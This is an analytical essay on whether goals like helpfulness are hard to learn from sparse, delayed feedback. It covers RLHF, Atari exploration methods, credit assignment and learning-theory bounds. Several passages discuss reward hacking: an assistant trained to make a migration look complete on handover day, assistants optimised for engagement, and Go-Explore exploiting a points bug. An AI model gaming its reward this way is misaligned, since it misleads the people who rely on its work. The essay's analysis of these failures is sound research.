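# Are long-horizon goals such as being helpful hard to learn from sparse feedback?

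## What does the claim say, and what does it assume?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. It chooses actions using a rule called the policy, which is now usually a neural network. One complete attempt at a task is a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, which is the sum averaged over many trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview, defines the best policy as the one that maximizes this expected sum. The framework is general enough that an action can be a joystick movement or a chatbot's next reply.

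The horizon of a task is the number of steps between its start and the point where someone can judge the result. A dense reward arrives at most of those steps, as when a game adds points for every coin. A sparse reward is zero or absent at almost every step and often arrives only at the end. In the extreme case, a trajectory of T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T has r_t = 0 for every t before T, so the total reward equals r_T. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on training agents built from language models, sets up its learning problem this way. Similarly, people who supply feedback can score only the final result, which is called outcome supervision, or score each intermediate step, which is called process supervision.

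Developers of AI assistants have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three stages. Developers first ask people to judge outputs from a language model, typically one already trained on a large amount of text. Most commonly, people pick the better of two outputs. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The reward in this last stage is therefore a prediction of how a person would judge the output.

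### The argument

Some writers on AI alignment hold that a goal such as "be helpful" is, for a learner of this kind, much like the video games that defeated early reinforcement learning agents. The usual reference is Montezuma's Revenge, which *Beating Atari with Natural Language* (2017) described as a key testing ground for work on sparse rewards. Written out as an argument, the claim runs roughly as follows:

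1. Being helpful over a long task takes many correct steps.
2. Feedback on such a task comes late and amounts to little more than "good" or "bad".
3. A learner with such feedback rarely reaches a success, and has no way to work out which step mattered.
4. So feedback alone will not teach the goal.

Suppose an assistant has to move a small firm's customer records to a new system. It must complete ten steps: export the old records, check the count, match old fields to new ones, repair the date formats, merge duplicates, carry over each customer's contact permissions, run a trial import, compare a sample, run the full import, and switch off the old system. The owner finds out whether anything was lost only weeks later, perhaps when a customer phones about an order that is missing from the new system. The owner's verdict at that point is the only reward.

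The arithmetic is simple if each step goes right with probability p, independently of the others, and all ten have to go right. The chance of a clean migration is then p¹⁰, so one success takes 1/p¹⁰ attempts on average. If an attempt fails, the chance that a particular step, such as matching the fields, went wrong is (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰).

| Chance that each step goes right | Chance that all ten do | Average attempts per success | Chance that a given step was wrong, after a failure |
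|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.001 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | about 0.35 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | about 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

The task and the single late verdict are the same in all three rows, but success is very rare in the first row and normal in the last. Premises 1 and 2 hold in every row, while premise 3, or at least the half about rarity, holds only in the first. So premises 1 and 2 do not entail premise 3. The argument needs a further premise, which its proponents tend to leave unstated: the learner often gets individual steps wrong before training on the feedback begins.

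For an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random, the extra premise is plainly true. For a language model trained on many guides to moving databases, one would have to test it by measuring the model's pass rate, the share of its attempts at the task that succeed. Learning theorists use a related notion, coverage, which is how much probability the starting policy (or the available data) already gives to good trajectories. Both quantities depend on the learner as well as the task, so the length of the task doesn't determine them.

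### Three difficulties under one name

People who say that sparse feedback makes a goal hard to learn may mean any of three difficulties, and solving one may not help with the others.

Exploration means trying actions to find ones that lead to reward. In the first row of the table, the assistant would fail more than a thousand times, on average, before the owner was satisfied once. Until then every attempt earns the same reward, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to move the policy. Murphy describes the agent as getting feedback only on the rare occasions when it achieves a goal unknown to it. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) includes a simulated task in which a single success took more than 12 million samples, about as many as a task of 23 or 24 steps would require if each step had a 50% chance of success.

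A simulator can run 12 million times, but a thousand failed migrations would leave a thousand firms with missing records, and each result would take weeks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that the worst case in simulation is a restart, whereas real tasks have outcomes so harmful that an agent must learn to avoid them without ever experiencing them. Blind search for a rare success does nearly the opposite, because it fails many times before it succeeds.

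Once results come in, the second difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which steps of a trajectory caused its result. Leike and colleagues give the example of asking which moves on a Go board won the match. In the middle row of the table, the chance that the assistant matched the fields incorrectly is 0.10 before the owner's complaint and 0.15 after it. The owner has waited weeks for a result that barely raises the probability that any one step was wrong. The average failed attempt at p = 0.9 also contains about eight and a half correct steps, and a training method that spreads the final reward evenly over the trajectory will discourage those along with the mistake.

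*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes this error and its opposite. Training makes useful actions less likely when the trajectory fails and redundant actions more likely when it succeeds. If the assistant exports the records three times and nothing goes missing, training also reinforces the two unnecessary exports.

We can measure the information in such feedback in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At p = 0.5, separate verdicts on the migration's ten steps would carry ten bits in total, while the single verdict at the end carries about 0.01, because the owner was almost certain to say "no". At p = 0.9, the gap narrows to 4.7 bits against 0.93. Premise 2 is therefore right that a late verdict on the whole task carries little information, but how little again depends on how good the learner already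 is.

The second half of premise 3 is also worded too strongly. A single trajectory doesn't show which step mattered, but many trajectories together do. At p = 0.9, attempts in which the assistant matches the fields correctly succeed about 39 percent of the time, and attempts in which it doesn't never succeed, so the correct action comes out ahead when averaged over enough attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* calls sparse outcome rewards unbiased and attributes the difficulty to the number of trajectories they require. That number may be prohibitive, but premise 3 as usually worded suggests that learning is close to impossible. Researchers do not regard the practical problem as solved. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) calls learning from sparse and delayed feedback over long horizons an open challenge, and its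 test tasks are small puzzles with keys and doors.

Specification is the separate problem of stating, in a reward or in instructions to judges, what result people want. "Nothing lost" becomes unclear when the assistant merges two customers who share a name, or carries over every record but drops the contact permissions. And if the owner judges the work on the day of the handover, training will favour whatever makes the new system look complete that day. Scoring well on the given reward while failing to do what people wanted is called reward hacking. Better exploration does not fix it. If anything, a more thorough search is more likely to find ways to score well without producing the result people wanted.

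Murphy distinguishes reward hacking, which he treats as a fault in the reward function, from sparse reward, which he introduces by noting that even a correct reward function is not always easy to optimise. Leike and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

### What each premise can support

Premise 1 matters for exploration, since every additional step that has to go right makes success rarer. Premise 2 matters mainly for credit assignment. Premise 3 combines exploration and credit assignment, and it would be better as two premises, because a learner may have either problem without the other. For example, the assistant in the last row of the table has almost no exploration problem, but it still has a credit-assignment problem, because about one migration in ten fails and the owner's complaint does not identify what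 caused the failure.

None of the premises is about specification, meaning whether the feedback measures the intended goal. This is a problem because the conclusion is about "the goal", and feedback might fail to teach a goal in two ways. The assistant might stay bad at migrations and keep losing records, or it might become very good at something else, such as pleasing owners on handover day. The premises, if true, support the first outcome. Many people who worry about alignment have the second in mind, and to support it they need an argument about what the feedback measures, not how seldom it arrives.

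Late feedback can turn into a problem of specification. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply the vocabulary of credit assignment to assistants in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that the results people care about in advice on relationships or hard decisions, such as less regret or steady progress toward a goal, arrive after the conversation has ended and are hard to observe at scale. Developers therefore train on more plentiful signals, such as engagement and perceived helpfulness, and the assistant becomes good at producing those. In the example, the developer cannot wait weeks for the owner's verdict and so asks for a rating on the day.

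Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, but the label seems to fit only part of what they describe. The game-playing agent got almost no reward, while the assistant in their account gets a lot of reward for the wrong thing. This part of their position paper is an argument, with no experiment to isolate the mechanism. If they are right, premise 2 is often false of how developers train assistants, but that should not reassure anyone, because the plentiful reward is for the wrong thing.

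Premise 2 can also fail in a more benign way. The owner, or a program, could check the record count after the second step. In RLHF the judges mostly compare finished replies, so the wait for a verdict need not be long. Even prompt feedback can be crude, however. Pairwise comparisons record which option won but not by how much, and Casper and colleagues give a small example of the effect. Suppose an evaluator always rates one kind of action 1, and rates another kind 10 in 40 percent of cases and 0 in the other 60 percent, where the evaluator overlooks its value. Pairwise comparisons will favour the first kind, although the second has an average rating of 4.

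The table's arithmetic also assumes that one wrong step makes the whole task fail, but mistakes in real work can often be repaired. For example, an assistant that checks a sample after the trial import may discover that it matched the fields badly, and go back. When repair is possible, multiplying the ten probabilities understates the chance of success. Multiplying can also overstate it, because an early mistake may make later ones more likely.

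The words "alone" and "will not" also make the conclusion stronger than the premises support. "Alone" excludes other sources of learning, such as written instructions, demonstrations of good work or prior training on text, and hardly any current assistant learns without these. "Will not" is too strong because successes in premise 3 are only rare. The premises support, at most, the claim that a learner that starts out bad at the steps learns slowly from this kind of feedback.

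### Where the comparison comes from

Parts of the analogy between helpfulness and hard video games appear in several works on alignment, usually as one item in a longer list. No single text seems to have introduced the analogy.

Leike and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company DeepMind, also open with games but make nearly the opposite point, that the first obstacle is specifying the reward. An Atari game has a score and a board game has a winner, but answering emails or running a business comes with no reward function. They propose learning the reward from a user's feedback and leaving credit assignment to the reinforcement learning algorithm, so that the user only has to evaluate outcomes. This proposal rests on their explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

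Later in their paper, they list sparse rewards among the reasons an agent might behave badly even when its reward is right. They discuss delayed effects separately, using the example of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, which people cannot evaluate unaided. For such tasks, they suggest training other agents to help with the evaluation, an approach related to iterated amplification.

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which require some other approach. They class sparse rewards as a tractable problem, a complication of exploration, and long conversations as a fundamental one. Because budgets are finite, developers must trade the quality and efficiency of feedback against the inclusion of long conversations, and either choice tends to make RLHF less effective in those conversations.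 This classification implies that the expense of judging long interactions is a deeper obstacle to long-horizon helpfulness than the rarity of success, which is not quite what the analogy with games suggests.

The closest thing to a direct statement of the link between long-horizon goals and sparse feedback is in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature on AI agents. It lists "feedback sparsity", meaning that alignment signals are delayed and infrequent, as one of the problems of long-horizon alignment, along with the drift of objectives over time and the difficulty of capturing every relevant value in an open-ended task. The entry on feedback sparsity is a few words long and reports no measurement. The survey mentions two possible remedies, splitting a long objective into parts that are easier to align and training agents to reassess their course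 periodically. It found no benchmark in the work it cites that tests whether either remedy preserves an objective over hours or days.

Others have begun to treat open-ended help as a credit-assignment problem and build methods for it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, describes work on emotional-support dialogue that combines immediate credit for a reply with delayed credit for its later effect on the conversation.

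## Why did rare rewards defeat game-playing agents?

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves a character through a series of rooms, collecting keys and diamonds. The player earns the first points by getting a key in the first room. To reach it, the character has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a moving skull, and climb a third ladder.

DeepMind's DQN agent learned to play many Atari games in 2015, but it never scored above zero on Montezuma's Revenge during training, according to *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023) in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. Later agents did a little better. In a blog post, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Stanley and Clune (2018) wrote that ordinary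 algorithms usually failed to leave the first room and scored 400 or lower. *Go-Explore*, the fuller paper by the same group (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), reports that such algorithms scored at most 2,500, even after as many as 22 billion frames of play.

Pitfall, another Atari game, was even harder. It has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, and many actions, such as running into an enemy, lose a few points. Ordinary agents scored zero or less and learned to stand still or pace near the start. This was reasonable given their experience, since moving had lost them points and never earned any.

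### The odds of reaching the first key

OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a blog post, breaks the chance of getting the first key into a product:

p(key) = p(down ladder 1) × p(down rope) × p(down ladder 2) × p(over skull) × p(up ladder 3)

Salimans and Chen (2018) report that uniformly random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. Suppose each attempt lasts 100 steps before the character dies, so that the reward comes about once in 5,000 attempts. That rate would result if the route to the key had five parts and the player had about an 18% chance of completing each one it reached. A random player may therefore have a fair chance at each part and still almost never complete the route. If the chance were 50% per part, getting the key would take about 32 attempts on average. At 18%, adding a second stretch as hard as the first before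 any reward would raise the average from 5,000 attempts to 25 million.

Salimans and Chen also study the effect in a toy problem, the blind cliff walk. The agent faces N positions in a row. At each position, one action moves it to the next position and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. Only the last position gives a reward. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find it, or about a million when N is 20. The customer-records migration with a 50% chance of success at every step has the same structure, with N equal to 10.

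Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe the expected return as flat until the first reward arrives. The agent therefore keeps choosing actions at random, even though random choice has not yet found the reward.

But rarity can't be the whole explanation. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that even a random player reaches the first key every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room every few million. DQN trained on 50 million frames. They conclude that the early failures were not necessarily due to poor exploration.

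The other possible explanation is credit assignment, since the points for the key arrive only after a long string of moves. Standard algorithms handle this delay in one of two ways. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimated value of each step toward the estimate for the next step, so the effect of a reward travels backwards gradually. Monte Carlo learning credits each step with everything the agent earned afterwards, including rewards the step did not cause, so it needs many trajectories to average out the noise. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its errors grows exponentially with the delay, and that in Monte Carlo learning the number of states affected by a delayed reward can grow exponentially.

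OpenAI considered exploration the harder of the two problems in Montezuma's Revenge. This fits what Burda and colleagues observed, because a random player can stumble on the first key but has almost no chance of getting through the rest of the level that way.

### What raised the scores

Three groups made large gains on these games in 2018 and 2019, each by giving the agent something the game's points did not provide. PPO in the table stands for proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that Burda and colleagues ran without additions for comparison.

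| Method | What it adds to the game's reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | Nothing | 2,497 | 0 |
| Restarts along a demonstration (Salimans and Chen) | Saved points on one successful route | 74,500 | Training did not work |
| Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues) | A measure of how unfamiliar each screen is | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore, screen images only (Ecoffet and colleagues) | A memory of places reached, and a way back to them | 43,763 | Search found no reward |
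| Go-Explore with domain knowledge (Ecoffet and colleagues) | The same, plus the character's position, the room and other facts about the game | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Average human player | | 4,753 | 6,464 |

The scores are not strictly comparable because the agents faced different amounts of randomness. Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can do well by memorising one sequence of moves. To prevent this, researchers often use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Burda and colleagues trained with sticky actions throughout, Ecoffet and colleagues introduced randomness only after the search, and Salimans and Chen's headline score comes from a nearly deterministic game.

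For their demonstration, Salimans and Chen recorded one successful game. They were novices, so they used a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and the recording scored 71,500. Training starts near the end of the recording. To learn the first key, for instance, the agent begins directly in front of it and needs a single jump. Once at least 20 percent of attempts match or beat the recorded score from that point on, the program moves the starting point slightly earlier, to halfway up the ladder, then to the far side of the skull, then to the rope. Eventually the agent plays from the beginning. At each stage it has already mastered most of what lies ahead, so it has only a short stretch to discover. On the cliff walk, this reduces the learning time from exponential to quadratic in N, since the agent needs around N steps of practice for each of N positions. At N = 20 that is in the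 region of 400 steps instead of a million. (The blog post had called the improvement linear.)

The recording shows where success is close. It adds no points to the agent's score, and the agent isn't trained to copy it. The trained agent beat the recording by picking up extra diamonds. But its skill was narrow, and its average score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions. On Pitfall, the researchers could not find settings that worked for the full sequence of restarts.

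Burda and colleagues used no human play at all. Their method pays the agent a bonus for reaching screens unlike the ones it has already seen. A first neural network, f, has random weights that never change, and it converts each screen x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's experience to predict those numbers. Its predictions are good for familiar screens and poor for new ones, so the squared error can serve as the bonus:

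i_t = ‖f̂(x_t) − f(x_t)‖²

The agent then trains on the sum of i_t and the game's own reward, which turns a sparse reward into a dense one. Even without the game's points, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, because seeking new rooms led them to collect keys and open doors.

Novelty is only loosely related to winning, though. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them by passing two easier doors that would reward it immediately. Agents trained with the bonus rarely did this. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method handles local exploration, such as finding out whether to touch an object, but not exploration that requires coordinating decisions over a long time. Agents that had run out of reliable rewards also started jumping back and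 forth over the skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in their experience.

Go-Explore addresses a weakness in this kind of search. An agent that finds a promising place usually has to return by repeating its earlier moves with some randomness mixed in, and the randomness can stop it from getting there. If 1 percent of actions are random and any random action is fatal, a route of 100 actions succeeds 37 percent of the time and a route of 500 succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore separate returning from exploring. Their program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, treating two screens as the same situation if they look identical when shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the game saved at that point, takes up to 100 random actions, and adds any new situations it reaches to the archive.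 This phase uses no neural network. After 1.2 billion frames, 57 of 100 runs had solved the first level.

The search produces a fixed list of moves, which would fail as soon as the game varied. In a second phase, the researchers turn on randomness and train a network to cope with variation, applying Salimans and Chen's restarts to trajectories the program found itself. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), reached a mean score of 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge, and its search found trajectories with superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games tested.

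In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the highest-scoring trajectory in the archive exploited a bug that lets the character stay in the treasure room at the end of the level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Before the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out the trajectories that triggered the bug. Their program had largely overcome the exploration problem on this level, but it then had a specification problem, because the score kept rising while the character made no further progress.

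### Moving the reward to earlier steps

All of these methods help an agent reach more rewards. RUDDER instead takes a reward that has already arrived and divides it among the steps of the game. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a network with a memory to predict the final score at every step of a completed game. Each step then receives the change it made to the prediction as its reward.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point at the end if it has picked up a key and opened a door. The predicted score might be 0.1 at the start, 0.5 after the agent takes the key and 1 after it opens the door. The redistributed rewards are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. They add up to the original point, and a correction at the end makes up for any error in the predictions. The researchers prove that the best policy stays the same, because the total reward for each trajectory does not change.

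In one of the tasks used to test RUDDER, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right pair far sooner than the methods it was compared with. The gains on Atari were more modest. Across 52 games, adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning in 32 and raised final scores in 29, with PPO alone ahead in the rest. The clearest improvements came in four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards, including Bowling. They contrast these games with Montezuma's Revenge, where extensive exploration matters more.

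RUDDER's extra information comes from comparing completed games with different results, so it needs some good results to compare. If every game has ended with zero reward, the network will predict zero throughout and there is no reward to redistribute. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors to RUDDER that divide the final reward in other ways. One spreads it evenly over all the steps.

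Because of this limitation, *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) supplies the good results as demonstrations. Demonstrations are usually scarce, and a prediction network needs many examples, so the method instead borrows a technique that biologists use to compare proteins. It converts each demonstration into a sequence of events, such as obtaining a particular tool, and lines the sequences up to find the events they share. A new trajectory earns reward whenever its next event improves its match with this common pattern. In a small task with a key and a chest, where the researchers trained on two to ten games, alignment identified the important steps 96 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the original RUDDER network.

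Patil and colleagues also tried Align-RUDDER on mining a diamond in Minecraft, which requires a series of tools and materials. The contest that posed this task offered intermediate rewards, but the researchers rewarded only the diamond, according to a blog post from their university, JKU Linz. They report that Align-RUDDER obtained a diamond, "though not frequently". No entrant in the 2019 contest had obtained one.

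### One hard game did not predict another

Montezuma's Revenge became such a popular test that researchers began tuning their methods on it. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested how much this tuning helped. They added each of several exploration bonuses to the same learning agent, trained each version for 200 million frames, and compared them with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes its best-known action and otherwise takes a random one.

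The exploration bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where an older bonus based on counting visits did as well as the newer ones. But they did no better than ε-greedy on five of six hard-exploration games, and they tended to hurt performance on easy games. The test put random network distillation at some disadvantage, because it left out other techniques from the original paper and allowed about a tenth of the experience. Even so, the results undermine the assumption that a method that succeeds on one game with rare rewards will work for rare rewards in general. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that progress on the other games may have come from better credit assignment in the underlying agents.

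Catacora Ocana and colleagues cite a 2020 paper from Taïga's group for the same conclusion and explain it by the features of each environment. Random network distillation does poorly where irrelevant things move on the screen or where the agent must retrace its steps. Restart methods need an environment that can begin from any chosen state. Which method works therefore depends largely on properties of the task other than sparse reward.

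The agent's design also affects how well it learns from rare rewards. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside it. DreamerV2 matched a curiosity-based method on Montezuma's Revenge without any exploration bonus, though with one setting adjusted for that game. One explanation the paper offers is that the model's reward predictions generalize to similar situations, which smooths out the rare rewards.

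### What the analogy can borrow

The restart experiment is the most useful of these results for judging the comparison with helpfulness, because Salimans and Chen kept rewards exactly as rare as they had been for the agents that failed, adding none for intermediate steps such as reaching the rope or clearing the skull. The agent still learned the game because it started each attempt within reach of a reward. The earlier failures are therefore evidence about undirected search, in which a network with random initial weights tries nearly random actions, rather than evidence that sparse reward prevents learning in general.

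Pitfall is an even poorer example of sparse feedback. Its agents received small penalties quite often, and learned from them to stay where they were.

Anyone who uses these games to argue that helpfulness is hard to learn therefore has to show that an assistant starts out knowing as little as the game-playing agents did. Pretraining on text is an obvious reason to doubt that it does. Worst-case bounds in learning theory do confirm that learners with only sparse rewards to guide them can need exponentially many attempts.

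Optimists also can't assume that the remedies from games will fully carry over. Restarts and Go-Explore both relied on reloading a saved game thousands of times and reading the score immediately. A developer could let an assistant practise the last steps of a migration on copied customer records as often as necessary. But if the only feedback comes from customers who phone weeks later, reloading the records won't make it arrive sooner.

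## Must longer chains need more feedback?

Learning theorists often picture the worst case of sparse reward as a combination lock. At each of H steps, the learner chooses one of A actions. Exactly one sequence of actions opens the lock, and the learner finds out only after the last step whether it chose that sequence.

Suppose each of the Aᴴ possible sequences is equally likely to be the right one. Each failed attempt rules out only the sequence just tried, so the learner can do no better than try the sequences one at a time without repeating any. Whatever order it chooses, its chance of having opened the lock after k attempts is k/Aᴴ, and it needs (Aᴴ + 1)/2 attempts on average. A learner that guesses at random, and may repeat itself, needs Aᴴ on average. With A = 4 and H = 10 there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so the first learner needs about 524,000 attempts and the second about a million.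 Adding one more dial roughly quadruples both numbers.

This result is stronger than the failure of random play in Montezuma's Revenge because it applies to every possible algorithm. If being helpful were like opening this lock, no training method that used only feedback on the final outcome could avoid the problem.

### What makes the lock hard

Suppose a red light comes on as soon as the learner sets a dial wrongly. The learner can then work on the first dial until it is right, keep that setting, and move on to the second. This takes at most A × H = 40 attempts instead of a million. Even with only one light, placed after the fifth dial, the learner needs at most 2,048 attempts, because the light splits the lock into two locks of five dials with 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences each.

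If we replace the lights with a display that shows the number of correct dials after the learner has set all ten, the feedback is again a single number at the end. But the learner can change one dial at a time and see whether the count rises, falls or stays the same. Each dial has four positions, so the learner needs at most two changes to identify the correct one, and opens the lock within 22 attempts.

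So a long chain with a single piece of feedback at the end does not by itself make learning exponentially hard. The original lock is hard because the learner gets the same feedback for nine correct dials as for none, and sees nothing else that would distinguish the two cases.

Observations along the way can help a learner even if nobody rewards them. In Salimans and Chen's cliff walk, random play takes exponentially long to reach the end. But an agent that can see where it is, and remembers which action made it fall there, falls at most once at each position. With 20 positions, it reaches the end by its 21st attempt, without earning any reward before then. An assistant migrating customer records also has more to learn from than someone at the silent lock, because it sees error messages and record counts long before the owner's verdict.

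### When the horizon hardly matters

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result for every problem with a limited number of distinguishable situations, or states. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, they showed that the number of attempts needed to find a nearly optimal policy can grow with only the logarithm of the horizon. Others had conjectured that it must grow at least polynomially.

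Zhang, Ji and Du (2021) reached a sharper result in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* A bandit is a problem with a single decision per attempt. A learner's regret is the total reward it misses while learning, compared with the best policy. Over K attempts, with S states and A actions, they show that regret is at most about √(SAK) + S²A. The horizon enters only through logarithmic factors, so by this measure a long task is hardly worse than a single decision.

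These results rest on three assumptions. First, the total reward of an attempt is at most 1 however long the task is, so a longer task does not have more reward at stake. Second, the same rules govern every step. Third, the learner can recognise a state when it returns to it, and S is small enough that S²A is not too large.

The silent lock satisfies the first assumption but makes the third useless. The learner can recognise only the sequence it has dialled so far, and a lock with ten dials has 349,525 such partial sequences. The exponential growth now appears in S instead of H. Text has the same problem, because long conversations almost never produce exactly the same transcript twice.

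### Learning from totals alone

In the results for finite problems, the learner sees the reward of each step separately. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much the learner loses by seeing only the total reward.

The paper's main setting is offline, meaning the learner has n recorded trajectories and cannot collect more. An existing policy, which we'll call the data policy, produced them. Under process supervision, each trajectory includes the rewards r₁ to r_H. Under outcome supervision, it includes only their sum R, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner also has a list of N candidate reward functions, one of which is correct.

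The method is simple. The learner picks the candidate r̂ whose step rewards, summed over each trajectory, come closest to the recorded totals:

r̂ = the candidate r that minimises Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

Here s and a stand for the state and action at each step, and the outer sum runs over the recordings. The learner then adds these estimated rewards to a second batch of recordings and runs any algorithm that requires a reward at every step.

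The risk is that a new policy π goes where the data policy seldom went, and the estimates are wrong there. Coverage measures this risk by comparing how often the two policies take each action in each state:

C = the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of P_π(s, a) / P_data(s, a)

If C = 4, the data policy takes each of π's steps at least a quarter as often as π does, so a small C means good coverage. Comparing the probabilities of entire trajectories instead gives a number that is never smaller than C and can be exponentially larger. Suppose the recordings come from random dialling on the lock that displays a count. Each correct setting has probability 1/4, so C = 4. The full correct sequence has probability 1/4¹⁰, so the number for entire trajectories is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

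Since outcome data attach a reward only to the entire trajectory, one would expect the learner to need good coverage of entire trajectories. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of π is at most a constant times

√(H³ × C × log(N/δ) / n)

To reduce this error to ε, the learner needs a number of recordings proportional to H³ × C × log(N/δ)/ε². If C stays the same, doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by eight, which is a substantial increase, but the growth is polynomial. Many standard methods that see every step's reward also need data in proportion to C/ε². In this sense, outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision. To choose the best policy from a set, the learner needs good coverage of every policy in the set, though a cautious version that discounts poorly covered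 regions needs good coverage only of the best policy.

### How totals reveal enough about steps

Errors in the estimates for individual steps can cancel out. An estimate might overrate one step by 0.2 and underrate a later one by 0.2, and still match every recorded total. A new policy that took the overrated step but not the underrated one would then look better than it is.

Suppose a migration involves only two choices. The assistant exports the records as a spreadsheet or as a database file, then imports them in one batch or in several. Assume that both exports leave the assistant in the same state, and that the recordings show these totals:

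- Spreadsheet, one batch: 0.3
- Spreadsheet, several batches: 0.7
- Database file, one batch: 0.5

Importing in several batches is worth 0.4 more after a spreadsheet export. The state is the same after either export, so it must be worth 0.4 more after the database file too. Exporting a database file and importing it in several batches must therefore score 0.9, even if nobody recorded that combination. The totals don't determine how to divide the 0.9 between the two steps, because adding 0.2 to the reward for each export and subtracting 0.2 from the reward for each import would fit the recordings just as well. But this change leaves the total for every policy the same, so the learner can rank the policies without knowing what each step is worth.

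The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma extends this reasoning to longer chains. In the problems it covers, what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If the errors accumulated before a state varied widely between recordings, the errors after it couldn't reliably cancel them, and the totals wouldn't match. So if the totals fit well, the accumulated error must be nearly constant at any state the data policy visits often. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often. The lemma adds up the resulting error over the H steps, whereas the trajectory comparison can multiply a similar ratio H times. Up to logarithmic factors, the mean squared error of the total grows by at most a factor of H³ × C when the learner switches policies.

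### What poor coverage does to the theorem

In the silent lock example, the best policy always reaches the tenth dial with nine correct settings and then sets the last one correctly. If the recordings are again of random dialling, the data policy does so once in 4¹⁰ attempts on average, so C is 1,048,576, even though it compares single steps. The theorem still holds, but H³ × C is about a billion, far more than the number of possible sequences. A few thousand recordings would almost certainly contain no success, and then no method could learn anything from them about the right combination.

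The theorem also defines process supervision narrowly, as reporting the same rewards one by one instead of as a sum. On the silent lock the first nine rewards are always zero, so reporting them separately adds nothing. The red light adds information because it shows whether the learner is still on course. A person who marks each step of a migration as right or wrong gives feedback more like the red light. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms. That inference seems too quick when step labels contain information that the final reward lacks, though experiments are needed to test whether such labels help in practice.

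Better recordings lower C. If they come from a worker who sets each dial correctly with probability p, then C = 1/pᴴ, the same formula that gave the average number of attempts per success in the migration example. On a lock like this, C is one divided by the data policy's pass rate.

Length still matters if p stays fixed. With 100 dials, C is about 38,000 at p = 0.9 and 2.7 at p = 0.99. To keep coverage constant as tasks get longer, the worker's error rate per step must fall roughly as 1/H.

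Jia and colleagues note that when a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the state is all the text so far, coverage of single steps reduces to coverage of entire trajectories, because the last state contains everything that came before it. The theorem's improvement over earlier analyses then disappears, unless one can treat many different texts as the same state.

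### Learners that collect their own data

An offline learner is limited to the coverage of its recorded data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own trajectories and sees only the total reward of each. The paper replaces coverage with coverability, the coverage that the best possible mixture of data would give against all the policies under consideration.

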